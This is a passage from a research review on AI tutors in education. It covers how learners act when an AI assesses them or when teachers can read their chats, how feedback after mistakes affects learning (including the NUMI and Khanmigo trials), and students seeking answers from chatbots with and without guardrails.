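| Phone recording | No | 3.20 | 3.30 |
| Phone recording | Yes | 4.05 | 2.50 |

Students who imagined the phone recording expected a grade to make them much more anxious and less willing to speak. Those who imagined the AI assistant expected a grade to make only a small difference to their anxiety and almost none to their willingness. This suggests that students think practising with a responsive AI would prepare them for a graded conversation.

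But the students never practised or had the discussion. They took 85 seconds on average to complete the survey, so their answers are quick guesses about how they would feel. Each version of the story had its own survey link, and Wang and Li didn't assign students to the links at random. The groups were similar in gender, subject area, stage of study and confidence in speaking, but they may have differed in other ways. The AI assistant also had an advantage over the phone because it gave feedback.

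In these stories, the grade applied to the discussion with other people. Wang and Li didn't ask how students would feel if the practice with the AI counted or if a teacher listened to it. Their results are therefore compatible with keeping the practice private and grading the discussion that follows, but they can't show that this works better than grading both.

In a separate survey of 708 English learners, Wang and Li found that those who had recently spoken more with AI were less anxious about speaking and more willing to talk to people. The data come from a single point in time, and confident speakers may simply be more willing to practise.

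### Performing for an AI judge

An AI tutor that grades its learners evaluates them as well as teaching them. Most research on how people behave when an AI evaluates them comes from hiring and paid work, where they want to gain something.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 people in total. Most of the studies concerned job applications, college admissions or entry to a pool of research participants. When people thought an AI would assess them, they presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than when they expected a human assessor.

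In one of the studies, people described themselves as more analytical when they expected an assessor, especially an AI. On a seven-point scale of how analytically they approach tasks, people with no assessor averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. The differences are modest, but if an employer had accepted only people scoring above 6, 27% of the participants would have passed with an AI assessor and failed with a human one.

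Most of this evidence comes from people describing themselves. In seven of the twelve studies, people reported how they would approach a task, often in an imagined application. In four others, they ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Goergen and colleagues count the ranking as behaviour because it forced a choice, and in one of these studies, with 1,789 people, the result decided who entered the research pool. The remaining study was a pilot with 278 real applicants on the freelancing site Upwork. Those who thought an AI would assess them rated themselves 4.41 for being analytical, against 4.02 for those who expected a human, though the researchers couldn't guarantee that the two groups were alike.

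People seem to do this because they believe AI values analysis over feeling. When the researchers asked participants to write about why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuitions, the effect reversed. When an AI made the first assessment and a person made the final decision, the effect shrank but didn't disappear.

Students might similarly adjust their answers to suit what they think a tutor rewards. If they think the software looks for keywords, they may write "reciprocal" and "inverse" in an explanation of fractions without understanding either word. This is only a prediction, because the participants in these twelve studies were not trying to learn anything. The obvious precaution is for the tutor to tell students what it is looking for.

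Paid work gives a better view of what people produce. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to caption 20 pictures of everyday scenes. Each participant learned that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were. Every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar.

People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions than those who expected a human (251 characters on average, against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). They also pasted text into more of their captions (20.1% against 10.4%). Pasting suggests outside help, but it doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot.

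The quality of the captions is harder to judge because the graders disagreed. Almog and colleagues had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption. ChatGPT gave higher marks to people who had expected a human judge. The graduate students gave slightly higher marks to those who had expected ChatGPT, apparently because they rated pasted captions highly.

Among captions of equal length, both kinds of grader rated those written for a human higher, by between 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations. But expecting ChatGPT to be the judge made people write more, so adjusting for length removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The safest summary is that people wrote more, faster and with more outside help for an AI judge, and that their captions were rated slightly lower for their length.

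Every participant in this experiment had either an AI or a human marker, so the results don't show whether having no marker would be better. The rise in pasting should still worry anyone who plans to let an AI tutor mark homework, because a student who pastes an answer skips the thinking that the question was meant to prompt.

### When people think they are training an AI

Some learners may also think about the company that makes the tutor, especially if it uses chats to train its models. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool had participants play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

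In one experiment, players who were told that their decisions would teach an AI how to play were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. They continued to do so after learning that their decisions no longer trained the AI.

This experiment measured real decisions about small sums of one to six dollars. It didn't establish why people changed their behavior. Kool suggests they may not have been thinking about the AI's future, and the instructions may just have brought out their usual dislike of unfair offers.

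The bargaining-game experiments show that telling people how their data will be used can change the data they produce, and that the change can persist after that use ends. A fractions lesson is very different from a bargaining game and has no obvious counterpart to fairness. Still, a student who learns in September that a company trains its models on the chats may be writing guarded messages in November, even if the school has switched the training off. Because students are entitled to know how their chats are used, schools can't solve this by keeping quiet, but they can decide before the first session whether to allow training.

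### Does an audience make learners try harder?

Many teachers would say that students work harder when someone is watching, and some evidence supports this. Two of Vu's students said so. In the captioning experiment, people who expected a human judge pasted less and spent longer on each caption. They also expected to be happier with a high score than the ChatGPT group did (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). As the last section reported, quizzes tend to help more in class than outside it. Supervision may be one reason, and a tutor's privacy does not help learners who never open it.

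Research on employees suggests that monitoring has mixed effects. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company, and warns that monitoring may deter would-be cheaters but harm other people's motivation. Almog and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval in which monitoring reduced effort once it passed a certain level.

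Considering effort and openness separately partly resolves the disagreement. A student who wants to impress a teacher can work harder, but can also ask fewer questions, choose easier problems, or paste in a good answer. Working harder appeals to a student who mostly knows how to do the work. For a student who doesn't know why you flip the second fraction when dividing, trying harder may not help, and hiding the confusion is easier than resolving it. Being observed may therefore be most useful to the students who need the least help. This fits Karabenick and Knapp's finding about the students who struggled most, but no experiment has tested it with a tutor.

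If that is right, it would make sense to show teachers a student's effort but not their confusion. A teacher could see that a student spent twenty minutes on fractions and finished the set, and could praise them for it, without seeing every mistake. But teachers can't help with mistakes they don't see, so students need an easy way to share a conversation when they want to.

### The missing experiment on teachers reading chats

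The studies of AI differ a good deal in how close they come to a learner with a tutor.

| Study | Setting | What the researchers compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Tutoring | The same tutor under a "human" and an "AI" label | Ratings and interviews |
| Wang and Li | Imagined language practice | AI or phone, graded or ungraded discussion | Expected feelings |
| Hu and Li | Art education | Students with more and less fear of judgement | Survey answers |
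| Qi and Zhao | Questions asked online | Chatbot conversations and a public forum | Real messages |
| Goergen and colleagues | Hiring and admissions | AI or human assessor | Mostly self-reports, some real choices |
| Almog and colleagues | Paid work | AI or human judge | Real work, time and pasting |
| WashU | Bargaining game | Training an AI or just playing | Real decisions |

The only experiment with tutoring relied on students' own accounts, and the experiments that recorded behaviour took place in other settings. None of these researchers randomly assigned students to either a tutor whose chats their teacher could read or one whose chats stayed private. The claim that teacher access makes learners ask less and admit less is therefore an inference. The older experiments on help-seeking make it a reasonable one, but these studies did not measure the size of the effect.

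The real effect could be small. Students may already assume that the school can read anything they type on a school laptop, so promising them privacy would change little unless they believed the promise. They might also forget after a week that the teacher can read their chats, particularly if the teacher never mentions them.

The effect of feeling observed could also be larger than the experiments suggest. The strangers who judged captions online would never meet the people who wrote them, but a teacher will see the student again and may write their end-of-year report.

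In *The impact of artificial intelligence on learner–instructor interaction in online learning*, Seo, Tang and colleagues (2021) showed 12 students and 11 instructors a set of short illustrated stories about AI in online courses. In one, the software analysed students' clicks, quiz results and eye movements for the instructor. In another, it used their facial expressions to alert the instructor when somebody seemed distressed or uninterested. The participants liked the prospect of more personal support in large courses, but they were concerned about surveillance. Because the study recorded only 23 people's reactions to illustrated stories, it doesn't show how common these concerns are or whether they would change anyone's behaviour.

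A trial that varied only who can read the chats could settle much of this, and a later section describes how to run one. It would need to count the questions students ask and the mistakes they admit, as well as their scores, because students who hide their confusion can still hand in correct work.

Until somebody runs that trial, schools have to decide using the evidence they have. The experiments already show that people respond to the audience they believe they have. Before the learner types anything, a tutor should therefore say who can read the chat, in words a twelve-year-old would understand. It could say, "Your teacher can see which problems you finish, but not what you ask me unless you share it," provided the software works that way. If teachers can read the questions, the tutor should say so, even though some learners will then ask fewer.

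## How the tutor responds to a mistake

A learner who types 3/8 and gets back only the word "wrong" learns little. The tutor's next message might clear up the confusion or lead the learner to give up on fractions for the evening. Researchers use *feedback* to mean information people get about how they did on a task. It helps on average, but it does harm surprisingly often.

### Why feedback sometimes makes people worse

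Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 comparisons between people who got feedback on a task and people who didn't. Those who got feedback did better by 0.41 SD on average, but they did worse in more than a third of the comparisons, which is more than chance can explain. Whether the feedback reported success or failure made no difference on average.

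*Feedback Interventions* (1998) briefly explains the effects of feedback in terms of attention. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap. They can attend to only a few gaps at once, and feedback changes which ones they attend to. A learner who is thinking about a fractions problem will look for the error, but one who is thinking "I'm bad at maths" has less attention left for the problem and feels worse.

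Two results fit this account. Feedback helped less when it contained praise or harsh criticism, both of which turn people's attention towards themselves. It also helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, which leave people less attention to spare. Kluger and DeNisi conclude that the usual kind of feedback is least helpful to the people who probably need feedback most. They advise agreeing on a goal first and tying the feedback to it.

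Their comparisons included workplaces as well as schools. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) pooled 994 results from 435 studies, all in education, with about 61,000 people. The average gain was 0.48 SD after they removed 35 extreme results, and 17% of all the results were negative. The gain varied greatly with the kind of feedback.

| Kind of feedback | Results pooled | Average gain (SD) |
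|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishments | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective: right or wrong, typically with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information: the above, plus help with managing one's own learning | 42 | 0.99 |

A gain of 0.99 SD is more than one can expect from a tutor. Studies that tested one group before and after feedback found larger gains than studies with a control group (0.63 against 0.42). Journal articles also reported larger gains than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), probably because weak results are harder to publish. Half the results date from 1985 or earlier. The ranking of the three kinds of feedback is more credible than the size of the gain reported for each.

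Feedback had a smaller effect on motivation (0.33) than on knowledge and skills (0.51). About a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of those came from rewards or punishments that carried little information. A tutor that gives points for right answers is therefore probably using the weakest kind of feedback, and the kind most likely to reduce learners' motivation.

### From the wrong answer to the next attempt

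The tutor must first mark the answer correctly. For 3/4 ÷ 1/2, it should accept 3/2, 6/4, 1.5 and "one and a half". Rejecting 6/4 because the answer key has 3/2 does more harm than saying nothing. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes how NUMI, an AI maths tutor for pupils of about eleven to fourteen, handles this. One prompt scores every draft reply for correctness and usefulness, another rewrites weak drafts, and a third checks students' answers to the tutor's own questions against the worked solution.

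Working out why an answer is wrong may not help a tutor much. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), a review of more than a hundred publications, describes three studies by Derek Sleeman and colleagues in which human tutors teaching algebra either addressed each student's error or simply retaught the procedure. Both approaches worked better than no tutoring, but addressing the error worked no better than reteaching. Shute therefore advises against elaborate diagnosis, which takes a lot of resources and is often inaccurate.

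A language model makes it easy to diagnose a student's mistake, but the diagnosis isn't necessarily accurate. The tutor still needs some idea of whether the answer 3/8 came from a slip or a gap in understanding.

Next the tutor has to decide whether to respond immediately or wait. The evidence on timing conflicts. In one experiment in Shute's review, Albert Corbett and John Anderson varied how a programming tutor handled errors. Students whose tutor stepped in at every error and made them fix it finished the problems fastest, and they did as well on tests afterwards as students who had more control over when to get feedback and correct their mistakes.

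In one study, delaying feedback by up to 30 seconds slowed people's learning of a concept, but a week later they were better at applying it to something new. Instant correction may encourage learners to rely on help that won't be there later.

Shute suggests immediate feedback when a task is hard for the learner and delayed feedback when it is easy. She also warns against interrupting someone who is still working. The learner who has just submitted 3/8 should therefore get a reply straight away, but a tutor that can see each line of working should wait until the learner has finished.

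The choice between a hint and an explanation depends on how much the learner knows. Shute found that beginners and struggling students often do better with a direct explanation, while stronger students benefit from hints. In a 1976 study by Gerald Hanna, the strongest students scored highest when the feedback only told them whether they were right, while the weakest students scored highest when it also included an explanation.

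An explanation should also be short. Raymond Kulhavy and colleagues had undergraduates read a 2,400-word passage, answer 16 questions and get one of four kinds of feedback. The simplest gave only the correct answer. The most complicated also explained why the student's answer was wrong and pointed to the relevant part of the passage. Students learned more, and more efficiently, from the simplest feedback.

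That result seems to conflict with the high gains for high-information feedback. One possible explanation is that learners need to be able to use the information immediately. Chatbots can easily produce four paragraphs about a single fraction, so NUMI's designers limited each reply to one or two short chat bubbles.

After helping, the tutor gives the learner another attempt. Writing "try again" under 3/8 doesn't help much if the learner has no other idea, and Shute cites research in which weaker students gained more from seeing the correct answer. But once the learner has seen the answer, 3/2, the next attempt needs new numbers, such as 5/6 ÷ 1/3, which is 5/2. The tutor also shouldn't show the answer before the learner's first attempt. Feedback helped in studies that prevented students from looking ahead at the answers, but had inconsistent results in studies that didn't.

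The tutor should *fade* its help, giving less as the learner improves. It might work through all of one problem, give only the first step of the next, and give no help with the one after. Many older programs instead increased their help within a single problem, offering more and more specific hints that ended with the answer, and students learned to click through to the end. NUMI offers one hint about the first step, never the final answer, and then withholds the hint button until the student has attempted two more questions.

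Nobody has a reliable rule for how quickly a tutor should reduce its help. The help needs to last long enough to keep the learner from getting stuck, but not so long that the learner comes to depend on it.

### When mistakes help people learn

Some teaching methods invite mistakes. The learning scientist Manu Kapur developed *productive failure*, in which students try to solve a problem before anyone has taught them how. They usually fail, and then the teacher explains the standard method, often by comparing it with their attempts. For example, a class might try to work out how many half-litre bottles three quarters of a litre would fill before learning the rule for dividing fractions.

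In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies and found that students who tried problems before the lesson learned 0.36 standard deviations more than students who got the lesson first. For the youngest pupils, in grades two to five, the results favoured teaching first. Oreopoulos and colleagues add that struggle helps students only when they have enough support to prevent frustration and repeated attempts that teach nothing.

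The lesson is part of the method. A student who fails and then closes the chat has had only the failure.

*Error management training* is a similar idea for adults, mostly people learning to use computer software. Trainees explore with little guidance, and the trainer tells them that errors are a natural part of learning. Nina Keith and Michael Frese pooled 24 studies in 2008 and found an average gain of 0.44 SD over training that steered people away from errors or didn't encourage errors. The gain was much larger on new kinds of problems (0.80) than on problems like those in the training (0.20).

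Part of the method is therefore a matter of what people hear about their errors, and a tutor could easily say the same.

In 2001 Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate how sure they were of each answer, and then told them the correct answer. On a later test, people were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been sure about than the ones they had guessed, a finding known as the *hypercorrection effect*. A common explanation is that people are surprised to be wrong about something they were sure of, and surprise makes them pay attention.

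A learner convinced that division always makes a number smaller might therefore remember the correction to 3/8 better than a learner who guessed. A tutor could easily ask "how sure are you?" before marking an answer, but it's less clear whether it should adjust its feedback to the reply. Kulhavy and William Stock proposed giving longer feedback to students who thought their answer was wrong, but Shute reports that others couldn't replicate the results supporting this.

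All of this research assumes that the learner listens to the correction, but *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) suggests that people often don't. In five studies, 1,674 participants answered questions and were then told whether they were right or wrong. Because each question had only two possible answers, either message revealed the correct one. Yet participants who were told they were wrong did worse on a follow-up test than those who were told they were right.

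In one of the studies, which Eskreis-Winkler describes for general readers in *Oops!*, more than 300 telemarketers took a quiz on customer service. The two psychologists think people tune out after failing because failure threatens their view of themselves. In a later review, *You think failure is hard so is learning from it*, they compare this with investors who stop checking their finances when the stock market drops.

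Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, disputes the evidence. If two people learn nothing from the feedback and repeat their original guesses on the follow-up test, the one who first guessed right will score well and the one who guessed wrong will score badly. Spiller argues that this could produce the whole gap in scores in one of the main tasks, and reproduced the gap in an experiment that gave people no feedback.

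*Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures”* accepts that consistent guessing explains the results of some tasks. It argues that guessing doesn't explain the results of the original task, because that would require people to think they should stick to their first hunch instead of updating it.

The argument is unresolved, so building a tutor on the claim that people can't learn from failure would be unwise. Kluger and DeNisi's much larger body of evidence supports the milder claim that feedback tends to help less when it makes people think about themselves. On this evidence, mistakes are most useful when the learner receives a correction, knows enough to understand it, and loses nothing by having been wrong. Mistakes are likely to discourage a learner who is already struggling, who is told the answer is wrong but gets no help, or who takes the mistake as proof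 of being stupid.

### The NUMI trial

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested what an AI tutor adds after a mistake in a randomised trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In March 2026, nearly 7,000 pupils in grades six to eight at 20 schools used NUMI for one maths lesson of about 50 minutes, watching short videos and doing practice exercises on topics such as dividing fractions. About a week later, 6,327 of them took a four-question test without AI, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic other pupils had practised.

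The researchers randomly gave half the pupils the AI tutor. The other half had the same videos and exercises, and saw a worked solution after each mistake. With the AI, a pupil who got a question wrong usually had to go through the solution step by step. The tutor named the likely misconception and asked a short question at each step, often multiple-choice. Pupils could also click on any step for an explanation, or type a question.

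Separately, the researchers required half the pupils to give three correct answers in a row before leaving an exercise. Under this *mastery rule*, a mistake reset the count. The other pupils could move on after attempting one question. The researchers expected the rule to make the AI more useful, because pupils who can't skip ahead have a reason to find out what went wrong.

| | Neither | AI only | Rule only | AI and rule |
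|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed in the first exercise | 5.2 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Minutes spent on that exercise | 9.0 | 10.6 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| Pupils who got three in a row | 30% | 28% | 58% | 57% |
| Later test: practised topic | 39% | 37% | 37% | 39% |
| Later test: unpractised topic | 34% | 32% | 32% | 33% |

As intended, the rule nearly doubled both the number of questions pupils completed during the lesson and the share who got three in a row right, among those working without the AI. A week later, the pupils under the rule knew no more than those who had been free to move on.

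Some students may have got three right answers in a row by guessing, or by seeing many similar problems close together. Others may have understood the method that day and later forgotten it. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it gives good reason not to treat a short run of right answers as proof of learning.

The AI's clearest effect came right after mistakes. Among pupils with the mastery rule, the next attempt was correct about 40% of the time with the AI and 31.7% without it. Pupils with the AI needed 2.2 further attempts to get back to a correct answer, compared with 3.2 without it, but they took longer, at 8.2 minutes compared with 5.3.

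This comparison is weakened because it includes only pupils who made a mistake, and the AI changed who did. About 55% of pupils with the AI got the first question wrong, compared with 64% of those without it. Some pupils had also used the hint button before answering. After a mistake on the first question, the hints could explain most of the AI's small advantage on the next one. After a mistake on the second question, the AI's advantage was 9.4 percentage points, and 5.9 points remained after the researchers' most cautious adjustment for the hints. The step-by-step help therefore probably had some effect of its own.

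On the test a week later, among pupils with the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the AI correctly answered the question from the first practised exercise, against 37.0% of those without it. The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from the unpractised topic (34.1% and 33.9%), so the difference looks like the result of learning rather than of stronger pupils in the AI group.

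Here, "marginally significant" means that the p-value was 0.065, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A three-point gain is small, but a single lesson of practice without the AI or the rule had added only about four points on that exercise.

One reason to be cautious about that comparison is that the researchers' analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), named a different main outcome, the score on both practised questions minus the score on both unpractised ones. The plan lists the first exercise only as a secondary outcome, and it is dated 9 April 2026, after the pupils had taken the test. On the main outcome, the AI's advantage among pupils with the rule was 0.026 of a question, which is less than the margin of error.

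The other reason is that the gain is measured against pupils who had the mastery rule but no AI. The table shows that, across both practised questions, pupils with the AI and the rule did about as well as pupils who had neither. Those pupils used plain software that gave a worked solution after each mistake and didn't require them to continue, and they spent less time.

It's also unclear who benefited. The gain was larger among pupils with above-average maths scores (3.0 points) than among other pupils (0.5), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a gain of 5.9 points on topics they classed as harder and none on easier ones. But pupils without the AI scored better on the test for the "harder" topics than on the test for the "easier" ones (44% against 30%), so these labels aren't very informative.

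Several things may have hidden a larger effect. A four-question test measures learning only coarsely, the practice lasted one lesson, and the website was slow for the first half of the week, which would have held up the AI groups most. In FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, Oreopoulos claimed only that there were hints "it has some positive value against no AI at all". That seems about right, since the trial shows that an AI tutor can help pupils recover from a mistake during a lesson but only suggests that they remember more a week later.

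The mastery rule also matters to whether practice feels like a test. Nobody graded the pupils, but a wrong answer ended their streak, as the researchers intended, so practice still carried a small stake. The rule led pupils to do more work but did not measurably improve learning on its own. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest alternatives such as asking pupils to explain an error, or checking again after a delay before deciding they have mastered a skill. With a delayed check, one slip on an easy question also wouldn't send a pupil back to the start.

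### Extra practice and the moving finish line

Many practice programs respond to a mistake by adding another problem of the same kind. *When the Finish Line Moves* (Lim, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 2023 to 2025 records from ASSISTments, an American maths practice platform. Teachers can switch on a feature that gives students a similar problem as soon as they get one wrong. The study compared students who saw the extra problem with students who made a mistake on the same problem set but whose teacher hadn't switched the feature on.

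Students who got the extra problem scored about three to four percentage points higher on the next problem in the assignment. However, their odds of finishing the assignment were 16 to 18% lower. For a typical student, the chance of finishing fell from roughly 87% to 85%. Weaker students gained more on the next problem, but their completion rate also seemed to fall more.

A longer assignment is one reason students may stop early. But in a larger set of more than four million records, students were less likely to finish when the feature was on, even after Lim and colleagues controlled for the assignment's maximum possible length. They suggest that students judge how far they are from the end and get discouraged when it moves further away. A student who expects ten problems and gets an eleventh after a mistake may also see the extra problem as a punishment.

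Teachers chose whether to use the feature, so those who did may have had different students or set different work. The study also doesn't cover long-term learning. Even so, the feature could plausibly have caused the fall in completion, and that effect would be easy to reduce. A tutor could announce the extra problem in advance, put it in the next session, or drop a later problem to keep the total the same. Lim and colleagues propose testing the opposite design, in which right answers remove problems from the list.

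### Three replies to 3/8

The tutor could say only, "That's not right. The answer is 3/2." This is the quickest reply, and Kulhavy's experiment with the long passage is the best evidence for using it. It suits a learner who misread the division sign and will see the problem at once, and it may be enough for one who was confident and is now surprised. It is a poor reply for a learner who doesn't see why you flip the second fraction. In the NUMI trial, pupils without the AI got a full worked solution after a mistake, not just the answer, and still got the next question wrong about two-thirds of the time.

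The tutor could give a hint: "Not quite. How many halves fit into 3/4, more than one or less than one?" The question keeps attention on the fractions and away from the learner, as Kluger and DeNisi recommend, and the learner still has to do the division. Choosing "more than one" also shows the learner that 3/8 must be wrong, since it is less than one. NUMI's hints also offered a choice between the right idea and a plausible mistake. But the learner can guess between two options, and Shute's review suggests that a beginner may need the explanation instead.

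The tutor could also ask the learner to explain: "That isn't right yet. How did you get 3/8?" This is the response most likely to draw out "I don't get why you flip it", which the tutor needs to hear to address the actual confusion. High-information feedback has the largest average gains, and it is hard to give without knowing how the learner is thinking.

None of these studies compared the invitation with a hint or a verdict, though, and the algebra studies suggest that diagnosing the error may add little. The invitation also requires the learner to type. During a whole lesson with NUMI, only 42% of pupils with the AI and the mastery rule typed at least one substantive message about the maths. The researchers had worried in their analysis plan that open questions would discourage replies. "How did you get that?" can also sound like an oral exam, particularly to a learner who thinks a teacher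 will read the answer.

For a first mistake, the hint is the best default because it is quick to answer and the learner's choice helps the tutor judge whether 3/8 was a slip. The tutor can add "or tell me which part is confusing." If the learner picks "less than one" or types that flipping makes no sense, the tutor should stop hinting and explain the division in a few lines. It can then set 5/6 ÷ 1/3. If the learner gets that wrong too, the tutor should work through it in full and save the next fraction problem for another day.

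## What learners do when practice carries no consequences

The main objection to ungraded tutoring, as with ungraded quizzes, is that many students will skip it. Another worry with an AI tutor is that students who do use it can ask for the answers. If most learners do one or the other, they will get very little practice, even though ungraded practice makes it safe to admit mistakes.

The evidence partly supports this objection, since learners often ignore tutors in large numbers and some outside push seems to get them started. But grading practice answers is a poor way to stop learners copying them, because a student who copies from a chatbot gets a better mark.

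### Asking for help and asking for the answer

Researchers distinguish two ways of asking for help. In *instrumental* help-seeking, the learner asks for a hint or an explanation and still does the work of understanding. In *executive* help-seeking, or answer-seeking, the learner wants the finished solution. "I don't get why you flip it" is instrumental. "What's 3/4 ÷ 1/2?" is probably answer-seeking, and a general chatbot will usually reply 3/2 without asking what the learner has tried. A beginner may also ask for a full solution to study it, so the wording isn't a perfect guide.

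Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Regulating the AI Tutor*, studied what help teenagers ask for when they are only practising. They gave 98 ninth-graders at three German academic secondary schools a tutor running on the language model Mistral Large, and told them it was a chance to practise before a maths exam. Each student first picked goals from a list of eight. About 83% wanted step-by-step examples, 70% wanted to check their understanding, and only 12% chose "just give me the final solutions".

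Students' messages were less studious than their goals, but about three quarters of their requests were instrumental. On average, students revealed what they did or didn't understand in only 6% of their messages and judged the tutor's reply in 3%. The typical student never did either. Wanting final solutions was the only goal that reliably predicted behaviour. Students with that goal made executive requests 46% of the time, against 19% for the rest.

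The students scored lower after the session (57%) than before it (68%), but the drop is weak evidence that the session hurt their learning. The first test had three items on linear and quadratic maths and the second was on mathematical modelling, so the second may have been harder. Every student used the AI, so there is no comparison group. Students also had to send at least six relevant messages before they could finish, which may have produced some filler. Another AI sorted the messages, and experts were still checking its judgements.

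The study suggests that wanting to learn isn't enough. A fourteen-year-old may want to understand a topic but not know what to type.

### Better practice, worse exams

A chatbot's answer improves a learner's work whether or not the learner understands the answer, so better work with a chatbot does not by itself show learning. The usual way to measure learning is a test without AI, preferably some days later.

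Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this difference with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment covered four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any help.

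Some students also had an ordinary chat window running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Others had a version with *guardrails*, which are rules or prompts that stop a tutor from simply giving the answer. Teachers had helped write this version's instructions. A third group had no AI, and the table compares the other two groups with this one.

| Tool during practice | Practice grades | Exam grades without AI |
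|---|---|---|
| Open GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with guardrails | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the open version often asked for solutions and copied them, without noticing that they were learning less. Students with guardrails were more likely to ask for help or try an answer themselves, and the harm almost disappeared. But they learned no more than students who had only a textbook and notes. Oreopoulos and colleagues, who ran the NUMI trial, wonder whether students lost interest once they realised that the guarded tutor wouldn't give them answers.

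If the teachers had graded the practice, students with the guarded tutor would have earned more than double the marks of those without AI, despite learning about the same amount. Students with open GPT-4 would also have earned higher marks than those without AI, who then outscored them in the exam. Grades would have rewarded students for having an AI tool and given the others a reason to find one.

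Students also appear to copy from chatbots outside experiments. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review published in November 2026 by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford SCALE, describes a study of the American maths platform ALEKS. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems written as text, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which aren't. In proctored tests, where using AI would have been harder, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. FutureEd describes the practice problems as low-stakes, so this is good evidence for the objection, although the researchers inferred the copying from the pattern rather than observing it.

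### A button that switched off the guardrail

Guardrails only work on learners who stay with the guarded tutor, and learners can easily switch to ChatGPT. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, tested a tutor that let students bypass its guardrail. In one weekly lab of a large introductory programming course, students had three short coding tasks and a chatbot that explained ideas but wrote code only if they pressed a "See Solution" button. Staff told students they were welcome to use the button.

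Of the 885 students, half never pressed the button, 18% pressed it for one task, 18% for two, and 14% for all three. The main reasons for pressing it were help with solving the problem, time pressure, lack of self-control, and curiosity.

The researchers compared how often students pressed the solution button with their average on three supervised paper exams. Students who used it for one or two tasks averaged 72 and 73 respectively, about the same as the 73 averaged by those who never pressed it. Those who used it for every task averaged 66. The button may not have caused the lower scores, because struggling students had more reason to press it. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to use it for every task.

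The lab also counted for 1% of the course grade, and solving the tasks earned one of its ten marks, so a student who pressed the button was protecting 0.1% of the final grade. A deadline and a mark for finished code can get students to open the lab, but they can also lead students to skip the thinking. In the bottom quarter of the class, 52% of submissions and button clicks came on the last day.

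The exercise itself probably caused some of the clicking. The first task told students to ask the chatbot to write the function, the guardrail blocked this, and 39% of students then pressed the button for that task. The study supports the claim that many students won't take the answer even when it is one click away and openly allowed, but it doesn't show that half of students will switch off a guardrail.

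### Most mistakes pass without a question

The main problem in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo was that students rarely asked for help. The trial ran for two school years in the daily remedial maths sessions of 18 middle schools. In each school, researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which withheld answers and asked guiding questions. The other grades continued their usual remedial teaching, which in most schools included other maths software.

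According to *One Click Away*, students in the chosen grades averaged about 30 minutes of Khan Academy practice a week. Their maths scores rose slightly, by about 0.06 SD per school year and 0.08 SD in the second year. There was no reliable effect in the first year alone. These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions, and the implied gain for a student who took part throughout the second year was 0.14 SD. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy practice without AI give about the same gain per hour, so the practice alone may explain the whole effect.

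Message records from 563 students in the second year show that they gave Khanmigo little to respond to. The median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were short.

| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
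| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Jokes, essay requests and other off-task messages | 9.3% |

A student who replies with only an answer isn't necessarily being lazy, since a tutor that asks "what is 6 × 8?" should expect "48". But only about one message in seven contained something like "I don't get why you flip it". Fewer than one in eight asked for the answer, so with a guardrail in place, students saying too little was a bigger problem than students asking for answers. One student did want the answer, because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again.

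In January 2026 Khan Academy set its tutor's chat to open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy's leaders described the tutor as "a non-event" for most students and thought that many struggled to come up with questions to ask it.

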